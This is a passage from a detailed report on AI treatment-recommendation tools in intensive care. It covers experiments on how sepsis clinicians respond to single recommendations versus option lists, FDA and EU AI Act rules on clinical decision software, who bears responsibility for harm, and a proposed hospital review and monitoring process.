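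Players at the best setting scored about 30% better than unaided players but only about 2% better than the AI alone, so the AI by itself would have produced at least nine-tenths of the improvement. The 2% is probably slightly too high because it is the best result from many settings.

Even so, the players must have examined the tiles, because the screen did not show how the AI ranked them, and picking at random from the set would probably have scored lower than the AI's own choice. They chose well even though the AI had the same information about the board. A clinician at the bedside has information that the program lacks, and so might add more than the players did.

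Much of the benefit came from preventing bad moves. A hospital program could not reasonably stop a clinician from giving an unlisted treatment, so the 30% gain is weak evidence for how well a menu would work when clinicians are free to ignore it. Straitouri and colleagues also caution that they tested only one game, and that safety would need attention before anyone uses the method in high-stakes settings.

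### How intensive care clinicians use a list of treatments

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive care clinicians four sepsis cases each. The clinicians decided the first case without AI and saw a written AI recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw which measurements had most influenced how the AI classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a bar chart of five treatments, ranked by the value the AI estimated for each and coloured to show how often clinicians had used each one for similar patients.

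The researchers chose cases in which the program's recommendation differed from what most clinicians in the records did. Participants made the recommended choice about 42% of the time across the AI displays, compared with 33% when they saw no AI. Each display covers only 24 decisions, so even the combined difference of 9 points has an uncertainty interval of roughly −13 to 31. The study can't show whether offering alternatives changes how often people agree with an AI.

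The participants' comments are more informative. The researchers asked them to think aloud, and sorted them into four groups:

- Seven ignored the AI throughout.
- Twelve "negotiated" with it, accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others.
- Three either followed a recommendation completely or set it aside, depending on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

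Negotiation is a problem for the guarantees described earlier. One clinician in the study was willing to start a vasopressor as recommended, but decided to give fluid too after noticing that the patient had received none. Such guarantees would not cover this combined treatment, even though it may have been good care.

Some participants liked being able to compare outcomes across treatments. One abandoned a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few other clinicians had done so in similar cases. Others distrusted information about what other clinicians had done and worried that it would lead novices to copy common mistakes. A screen that marks options as common practice may therefore encourage clinicians to follow that practice more than to compare the options.

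Participants rated the cases about 1.1 points harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the alternatives than when they had no AI (interval 0.5 to 1.7). They may have thought more carefully, or just had more to read. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, with the alternatives last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the program could also have affected the ratings.

### Treatments people would not otherwise consider

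Listing a treatment can be enough to make a clinician consider it. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases, with a different display for each case. One patient had received a lot of fluid and was having more trouble breathing. Diuretics, which remove fluid from the body, appeared in every AI display for this patient, though not always as a recommendation.

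Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. With so few people, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. But the physicians' accounts support it. One said the patient would have had to get worse before diuretics came to mind.

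This is some of the best evidence that a list can lead clinicians to consider more treatments. It also means that the designer's choice of what to include matters even if the screen makes no recommendation, because treatments on the list get attention that equally good treatments left off it may not.

Physicians may examine the advice without going back to the patient's data. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used eye-tracking to study how 38 physicians in a simulated ICU handled unsafe recommendations. The physicians rejected most of the unsafe recommendations and looked at them for longer than at safe ones, but did not turn more to the usual clinical sources to check them. An experienced physician could spot the errors in this study, but a treatment that causes two or three extra deaths per hundred patients would look reasonable, however long a physician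 studied the recommendation.

### One recommendation compared with several

The most relevant and most recent experiment is reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). It randomised 228 US critical care physicians to receive AI advice that showed one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician decided on four to six complex cases, one of them without AI.

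The program found the 100 most similar patient records, calculated the death rate for each treatment among them, and ranked the treatments. The single recommendation was the treatment with the lowest death rate, which also always appeared in the list of options to consider. Physicians could choose any of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours, whether or not the program had listed them.

Five sepsis experts had rated every treatment for every case from 1 (most likely harmful) to 7 (most likely helpful). The researchers called a choice optimal if it had the top rating for that case. This measures agreement with the experts, whose ratings for 28 of the 88 treatments were so far apart that they needed discussion.

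| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

Physicians who saw one recommendation made significantly better choices than those who saw options to avoid. No other difference between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals in the table are uncorrected, so the interval for a single recommendation excludes 1 even though the corrected p-value is 0.077. The corrected p-value for one recommendation compared with options to consider was 0.14.

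The experiment therefore doesn't prove that one recommendation is better than a list, but it also doesn't support the idea that a list leads to better decisions. The options-to-consider group did about as well as physicians without AI, with an interval from roughly 8 percentage points worse to 12 points better. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive displays to protect physicians from bad advice, but the results suggested the opposite.

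The main analysis also differed from the one the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full seven-point ratings. The registered analysis again favoured one recommendation over options to avoid, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### Reliance on the listed options

The researchers then compared how often physicians chose a listed treatment with how often physicians without AI chose the same one. For treatments listed as options to consider, the share was 38.5% with AI and 15.6% without it.

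This would have helped if physicians had moved towards the list mainly when it was good. The share rose from 29.7% to 57.2% in the three cases with good lists and from 1.8% to 17.8% in the three with poor lists. These increases did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that physicians could tell a good list from a poor one. Any benefit from the good lists and the harm from the poor ones probably cancelled out, leaving decisions about as good as they were without AI.

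Physicians given one recommendation also relied on poor advice, but they more often improved it. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan, compared with 25.5% without AI (p = 0.09). Neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. When the recommendation was good, fewer physicians moved to a neighbouring treatment.

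Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation that seems wrong prompts physicians to reconsider the patient, whereas a list of options makes them spend their effort understanding the list. The physicians' comments fit this explanation. Seven wrote that the AI had made them rethink the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Six complained that the options conflicted, and five of them had seen a list of options. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

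The explanation is plausible, but the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and a few comments from 228 people are weak evidence. The physicians also received no training in what a list of options meant. A physician who knows that two treatments appear together because the records don't show which is better may find the conflict less frustrating and respond differently.

Physicians who were shown the list still chose an unlisted treatment in 61.5% of decisions. The worst-case value assumes that clinicians always choose from the menu, so it guarantees little about patient outcomes if they usually choose something else. The choice functions of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues would also need to allow for treatments outside the menu.

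### When a good option is missing

A poor list can do harm even if it doesn't completely hide a good option. When the options to avoid included a treatment that experts rated highly, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Leaving a good treatment off a menu may have a smaller effect, because it is a weaker signal against the treatment than marking it as something to avoid. But the diuretics case shows that people can fail to think of a treatment that nobody mentions.

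A program may also leave out an option because its model cannot represent it. Physicians in the experiment could choose conditional plans, such as giving fluid and then starting a vasopressor if the patient did not respond. The program could not list these plans because its model covered only fixed treatments for each four-hour period. In one case, physicians who saw a single recommendation built on it, choosing a conditional vasopressor plan 24 percentage points more often than physicians without AI.

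Lists may be least reliable for patients who have several very different plausible treatments, which is where lists seem most useful. Before the experiment, the researchers evaluated their program on the records of 6,928 patients, using reweighting and a score based on survival and changes in severity of illness. Overall, the program's recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' treatment (interval 1.22 to 4.61). When the program often found very different plausible treatments for a patient, its recommendations scored 1.43 points lower (interval −4.21 to 1.83). The program did worse relative to clinicians for these patients than for others, and the difference was statistically significant.

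These estimates have all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, but the pattern makes sense. Very different treatments are likely to look equally plausible when similar patients have had mixed results or the records are sparse. The program is also more likely to rank treatments wrongly in these cases, which are the ones where reviewers would rely on its list most.

### What nobody has tested

No known experiment has asked clinicians to choose among intensive care policies that cannot be ranked from patient records. The experiment with 228 physicians comes closest, but it offered single treatments for the next four hours and ranked them by death rate. Some of those treatments may well have had death rates too uncertain to tell apart. For example, if ten of the 100 similar patients received a treatment and two of them died, the true mortality could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. But the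 researchers did not select treatments for being hard to rank, or study how physicians would respond if told that they were.

Choosing a whole policy may also be harder than choosing a treatment. A clinician would have to understand how each policy responds as the patient's condition changes and, after choosing one, decide whether to stay with it. In the experiments so far, physicians made a single decision for each patient, so there is no evidence on how often they would switch between policies or combine them.

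Researchers could run a direct test by randomising physicians to see one policy, several policies labelled as having similar results, or those same several policies with a statement that the records cannot show which is better. They could put the policies in random order and, in some cases, leave out one that experts favour. They could follow each simulated patient through several decisions and ask physicians afterwards what they thought the label meant. Each group would need about 390 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in optimal choices from 47% to 57%. It would need more if each physician made several decisions.

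Until someone runs such a test, hospitals should not treat a list of options as a safeguard in itself. The existing experiments give some reason to let clinicians form their own plan before they see the list, since people are more likely to choose a treatment when it is listed, even if it is poor. They also give a reason to record the treatments clinicians choose outside the list, which may include good ones that the program left out.

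## Regulation, review and responsibility

In the United States, offering a list of options can affect whether software counts as a medical device, even though the list may not improve clinicians' decisions. Until January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected treatment software to offer a list if the developer wanted to avoid device regulation. It now tolerates a single recommendation in some cases. Neither version of the rule settles who approves the options or who is responsible if a patient dies after a clinician picks one.

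### Four criteria in US law

Congress set the criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if its intended use meets all four:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
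3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in guidance, which is not legally binding. It issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January.

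### From a list to a single recommendation

The FDA's 2022 guidance introduced lists of options, which the statute does not mention. Under that guidance, software was a device if it gave the user "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of several options or full information to weigh (quoted in FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) says that, under the guidance, only software that produced multiple recommendations could be exempt.

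Critics objected that this built artificial choice into the tools, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. If a patient's allergies ruled out every suitable antibiotic but one, a developer who wanted the exemption would still have had a reason to list others. The objection is serious because experiments suggest that physicians pick a treatment more often when it is listed, even if it is a poor one.

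Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. Barbara Evans petitioned the agency on constitutional grounds. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* describes her argument that limiting the information that reaches physicians also limits what they can tell patients.

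In 2026 the FDA kept its view that software fails criterion 3 if it gives a specific treatment output or directive. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic and another that assigns a patient with chronic back pain to a single type of care.

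Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that a single output still fails criterion 3 if other appropriate options exist. Many people instead take the guidance to mean that any single recommendation is now acceptable, but Hardian Health's reading fits the FDA's wording better. That wording is hard to apply because, as National Law Review points out, the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge that only one option is appropriate. The FDA's own examples suggest a fairly relaxed standard, since they involve antibiotics and back pain, about which doctors often disagree.

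On the stricter reading, the FDA still expects a list when the evidence is weak. If clinicians regularly use three treatments that cannot be ranked from the records, more than one is presumably appropriate, and a program that showed only the one with the highest estimate would fail criterion 3. A list can meet the criterion whether its options are equivalent, near-equivalent or indistinguishable on the evidence. The list can also be prioritized, so a developer could rank three indistinguishable treatments and still pass.

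### The criteria applied to three policies

Suppose an intensive care tool runs three policies like SODA-RL's on hourly data and shows what each would do next. None of the FDA's examples is exactly like this, but several are close, and they suggest these results:

| Criterion | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fail | The tool analyses repeated readings from monitors |
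| 2. Medical information | Fail | The FDA does not count such patterns as medical information |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Pass | The tool lists options and leaves the choice to the clinician |
| 4. Independent review | Fail | The clinician has little time to check the basis |

The hourly data alone would probably make the tool a device. Futoma and colleagues use vital signs that staff typically record about once an hour from bedside monitors. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. One of its examples is software that checks hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings for signs that a patient is getting worse. The FDA classes this software as a device even if it takes the readings from the patient's record.

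Software that uses less frequent measurements can be exempt. The FDA's list of exempt software includes a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids, provided it also meets criterion 4. Like the three-policy tool, that program offers a choice of fluids, but it uses one set of results a day and supports a less urgent decision. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous monitoring. It treats a series of troponin tests (a blood test for heart damage) over 24 hours as a pattern, so repeated lactate tests might count as one too.

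Urgency is a separate obstacle, because the FDA does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet criterion 4. The professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also warns that people rely more heavily on automated suggestions when they must act fast. Futoma and colleagues call low blood pressure in critical care a life-threatening emergency that clinicians must treat early. Offering three policies instead of one helps the tool meet criterion 3 but makes criterion 4 harder to meet, because three take longer to review.

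The boundary is unclear, and Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". In the transcript of the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explains that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device, and that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not always fail criterion 4.

A developer could reduce the urgency by asking clinicians to choose a policy during the morning round, when they have time to compare all three. The policies would still need hourly data, however, and a nurse or doctor following the chosen policy at 3 a.m. would again have little time to check its recommendation.

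### What independent review requires

Even when clinicians have plenty of time, a list can fail criterion 4 if they cannot examine the evidence behind it. The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because the developer does not properly disclose which information it uses, how the training and validation data differ, or which variables drive the recommendations. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression using published studies, fails because the user cannot read the full reports or see which studies best match the patient.

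The FDA accepts a ranked list of cancer drugs if the program shows how the developer selected the studies and how strong each one is, including the number of patients and whether the study was randomised. For policies learned from hospital records, comparable disclosure would include the effective sample size, the interval around each difference in value between policies, and a statement that the patients were not randomised.

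The FDA also recommends showing missing or unexpected data. This would matter for SODA-RL, which replaces any measurement not yet taken with the population median. A clinician reviewing the options for the 79-year-old patient described earlier should see that the blood pressure of 77 mmHg is not a recent reading.

Software that fails the criteria can still reach hospitals, but its developer must follow the rules for devices, which may include showing the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. That scrutiny seems appropriate for a tool that influences whether patients in shock receive fluids or vasopressors.

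### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An intensive care treatment tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because software that informs treatment decisions generally needs outside assessment as a medical device. Offering several options instead of one would not change its classification.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months.

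If a clinician sees three policies described as "similar" and concludes that a study has shown them to be equivalent, the clinician has misinterpreted the output. A provider that wants to meet Article 14 therefore has good reason to label options that have been shown to be equivalent differently from options that could not be told apart.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that the later date covers most medical devices that use AI.

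In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. In May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to keep medical devices within the Act's full scope, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

### Who approves the collection

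Futoma and colleagues propose that clinical experts vet a collection of policies before patients and clinicians use it. If the software is a medical device, a regulator would also have a say. The hospital also has a claim to decide, because it knows its patients, equipment and staffing. These roles are compatible, but someone also has to choose the margin within which policies count as similar, and a developer should not do this alone. A margin of 2 percentage points in mortality means accepting that one option may cause up to two more deaths per 100 patients than another. Clinicians and patients should help decide whether that is acceptable.

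Reviewers should assess the policies together as well as separately, because mixing them can be worse than following any one of them. Approval should apply only to the version of the collection that was reviewed, because rerunning the program can produce quite different policies.

Reviewers should see the policies that the developer left out. Futoma and colleagues tried five weights on the difference between policies, three safety thresholds and two measures of closeness to clinicians' behaviour. If they ran every combination, they made 30 runs and produced 120 policies. They describe three of these in detail. Selection on this scale is normal in research, but an expert who sees only three policies cannot tell whether a different threshold would have produced other equally plausible ones.

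It is less clear how much of this a clinician at the bedside should see. Listing every rejected treatment would take time to read and might draw attention to bad ones, but hiding them all could lead clinicians to assume that anything missing is inferior. The FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. Designers could follow this advice by showing a brief reason for each omission, such as "estimated to be worse", "too few similar patients" or "not covered by this program". The reason matters because only the first of these is evidence against a treatment.

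### When a choice counts as independent judgement

Under the 2022 guidance, a list of options counted as a sign that the professional, not the software, makes the decision. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can follow three conflicting recommendations at once. But a clinician can choose the top option without thinking as easily as they can accept a single recommendation.

Independent judgement requires a reason that does not come from the list itself. For example, a clinician might pick the vasopressor-first policy because the patient's lungs are already full of fluid. The log would record the same choice if the clinician had picked that policy only because it appeared first. Asking for a short reason would help reviewers tell the two cases apart, although busy clinicians might soon enter the same stock phrase every time.

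The FDA also recognises errors of omission, which occur when people fail to act because the software did not prompt them. This is another reason for clinicians to form their own plan before they see the options.

### Who answers for harm

The FDA's criteria determine whether software is a device, and the AI Act sets oversight duties for providers and hospitals. Neither specifies who should compensate a patient harmed by a treatment from the list.

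Holding the clinician responsible is natural, because the clinician made the choice. Futoma and colleagues expect providers to weigh the options using their own experience and expertise, and the FDA wants professionals to rely on their own judgement. A developer could add that the tool did not recommend one option over the others.

That defence is weak because the developer chose the records, the reward and the options, so the tool was not neutral towards the treatments it left out. A label such as "similar results expected" is also a claim that the choice matters little. If that claim is wrong, the people who wrote and approved the label bear much more responsibility than a clinician who trusted it.

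A fair division would depend on who could have prevented the harm:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The label said "equivalent", but the evidence did not support it | The developer and the reviewers who approved the label |
| The clinician ignored a known reason to avoid the treatment | The clinician |
| Staff on different shifts followed different policies | The hospital, through its handover rules |
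| The program left out a standard treatment without saying so | The developer and the reviewers |
| The label correctly said that the options could not be ranked, and the chosen one later proved worse | Perhaps nobody |

A harmed patient may deserve help even when nobody is at fault. A hospital that relies on treatments nobody can rank could agree in advance to support patients who suffer serious harm, as sponsors of clinical trials often do.

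Lawsuits would rarely reveal that an option is slightly worse. Suppose 16% of patients die with the chosen treatment and 14% would have died with the alternative, which would also have saved everyone the chosen treatment saved. The alternative would then have prevented 2 of every 16 deaths, or 12.5%. Civil courts usually require a more than 50% chance that a fault caused the harm, so a family would probably lose on this evidence, even though the treatment was causing two extra deaths per 100 patients. If the options are indistinguishable, nobody would even know about the 2-point difference, so someone has to monitor outcomes across many patients.

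### Uneven choices among supposed equals

If a tool presents two treatments as equal, clinicians may settle into different habits at different hospitals or with different groups of patients. Suppose one group receives treatment X 70% of the time and another 40%. This makes little difference if X and the alternative are truly equivalent, but if X raises mortality by 3 percentage points, the first group will have 0.9 more deaths per 100 patients.

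A hospital can detect uneven choices between groups much sooner than it can detect the resulting difference in mortality. About 40 patients per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between choice rates of 70% and 40%. Detecting a 0.9-point difference in a mortality of about 14% would take roughly 23,000 patients per group. Reviewers should therefore compare choices directly instead of waiting for differences in outcomes.

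Differences in treatment between groups of patients can be fair. One group may have more heart failure, which is a good reason to give less fluid. A hospital may favour fluids because it has few intensive care beds, but this is harder to defend if patients at poorer hospitals receive a worse treatment as a result. Reviewers should adjust for differences in illness, then look for an explanation of any remaining difference in treatment.

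Labels that are reliable for patients overall may be much less reliable for smaller groups. In the SODA-RL data, 23.9% of patients were non-white. An effective sample size of 220 would shrink to about 53 for these patients if the weights were spread evenly. At a mortality of 14%, the interval for a difference between two policies would widen from about ±6.5 to ±13 percentage points.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful analogy, though it concerns who gets a scarce service, not which treatment to give. The researchers simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care programme, using artificial records modelled on real ones. In one setting, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places, and about 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers used four methods to build many prediction models with nearly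 equal accuracy. For each model, they gave the places to the patients with the highest scores.

About 88% of the places went to patients who qualified, so each model left out about 100 of the 320 qualified patients. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients never received a place under any model. At 30%, the models left out nearly the same people every time, although many other selections would have served just as many qualified patients. Jain and colleagues could identify those selections only because they knew who later became ill, which a real hospital would not know.

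They also tried giving three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and allocating the rest by a weighted lottery among those just below. Averaged over many draws, this reduced the share of places going to qualified patients by only about 1%. The lottery added only modest variety in this setting, since two draws still agreed for 94% of patients, while two of the near-equal models agreed for 95% to 99%.

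The analogy is limited because fluids and vasopressors are not normally scarce, and its models predict illness rather than the effect of treatment. But it does show that several nearly equal models can make the same errors. SODA-RL's three policies all come from the same hospital's records and use the same 89 numbers, so they could all be wrong about the same patients, in which case offering a choice among them would not protect those patients.

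When the records don't show which option is better and the clinician has no preference, the program could pick one at random. This would prevent drift by keeping habits from forming, and it would produce much better evidence about which option works. It would also make the tool part of a clinical trial, which would need ethical approval and appropriate consent.

### A review process

A hospital could combine the proposal by Futoma and colleagues with safeguards for the display and for later monitoring. Researchers have tried only some of these steps, and mostly outside routine care:

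| Step | How far researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| 1. Experts review the charts of patients who received each option | Futoma and colleagues propose this but did not do it in their study. Zhang and colleagues read 50 patients' notes and found no reasons for specific treatments |
| 2. A trial compares the options | Futoma and colleagues propose this as a possible next stage. ARISE FLUIDS and CLOVERS tested fixed strategies, not learned policies |
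| 3. The screen shows a margin and an interval beside each option | Partly tried. Liu and colleagues displayed accepted and rejected doses using statistical bounds, but set no margin |
| 4. A visible label marks options that "cannot be ranked" | Proposed only |
| 5. Clinicians can choose outside the set | Tried on simulated cases by Sivaraman and colleagues |
| 6. The hospital logs choices and outcomes | Experiments have logged choices. Logging them with patients' outcomes during use of a collection is only proposed |
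| 7. A rule set in advance determines when to withdraw an option | Proposed only |

Chart review can reveal problems that a value estimate does not show, such as patients in comfort care or missing blood pressure readings. Reviewers should read charts for every option, including both patients who died and patients who survived, without knowing the program's scores. Chart review cannot establish safety, because even if reviewers find no serious harm from a treatment in 100 charts, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%.

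A trial would provide stronger evidence, but showing that three policies are equivalent within 2 percentage points of mortality would take about 5,200 patients per policy, as calculated earlier, or ten times as many in total as CLOVERS enrolled. A margin of 5 points would require only about 825 patients per policy, but few clinicians would call treatments equivalent if one might cause almost five more deaths per 100 patients. A smaller trial could still exclude large differences and measure side effects.

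The hospital could then choose the label by a fixed rule. If the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin, the label would be "similar results expected". If the interval shows that one option is worse by more than the margin, the program would remove it. A difference that is clear but may be smaller than the margin should appear as such. For the remaining cases, the screen could read:

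> Compared with policy A, policy B is estimated to result in between 6.5 fewer and 6.5 more deaths per 100 patients. The margin is 2 deaths per 100, and the two policies cannot be ranked. The comparison rests on information equivalent to about 220 patients.

An interval estimated from hospital records does not account for hidden confounding. A sensible rule would therefore reserve the label "similar results expected" for options supported by a randomised trial, and label the rest "cannot be ranked" even if their intervals are narrow.

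Choosing a treatment outside the set should take no more effort than choosing one from it. If an unlisted treatment requires a long written explanation, tired clinicians will pick a listed one to avoid the paperwork. Clinicians should be asked for the same kind of short reason for every choice, whether or not the treatment is listed.

For each decision, the log should contain the version of the program, the options and their order, the clinician's choice and reason, any later switch between policies, and the patient's outcome. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for comparing outcomes between options. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points in mortality between two options would require roughly 10,000 patients, and a hospital with 500 eligible patients a year would need 20 years to treat that many. Hospitals would have to combine their logs,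 and even then clinicians' reasons for choosing an option could bias the comparison.

Side effects can trigger an option's withdrawal much sooner. About 220 patients per option would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in reported pulmonary oedema in ARISE FLUIDS. The rule should also require a review when a new trial reports results, when clinicians almost never choose an option, or when local practice changes so much that the old records no longer apply.

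Reviewers should set the statistical threshold before they see any results, and it must allow for repeated checks. Testing the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% level gives about a 19% chance of a false alarm when two options are equal. A stricter threshold at each check prevents this, but real harm then takes longer to detect. Because the harm may be death, a hospital could reasonably suspend an option on weaker evidence than it would need to call that option inferior.

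Removing an action from a menu cannot lower the worst-case value as long as another action remains. But when a hospital withdraws a policy from a collection, patients partway through it have to switch to another, and the value of following the first policy and then the second may be unknown. Before the collection goes into use, the hospital should decide who will review these patients and what treatment they will receive until then.
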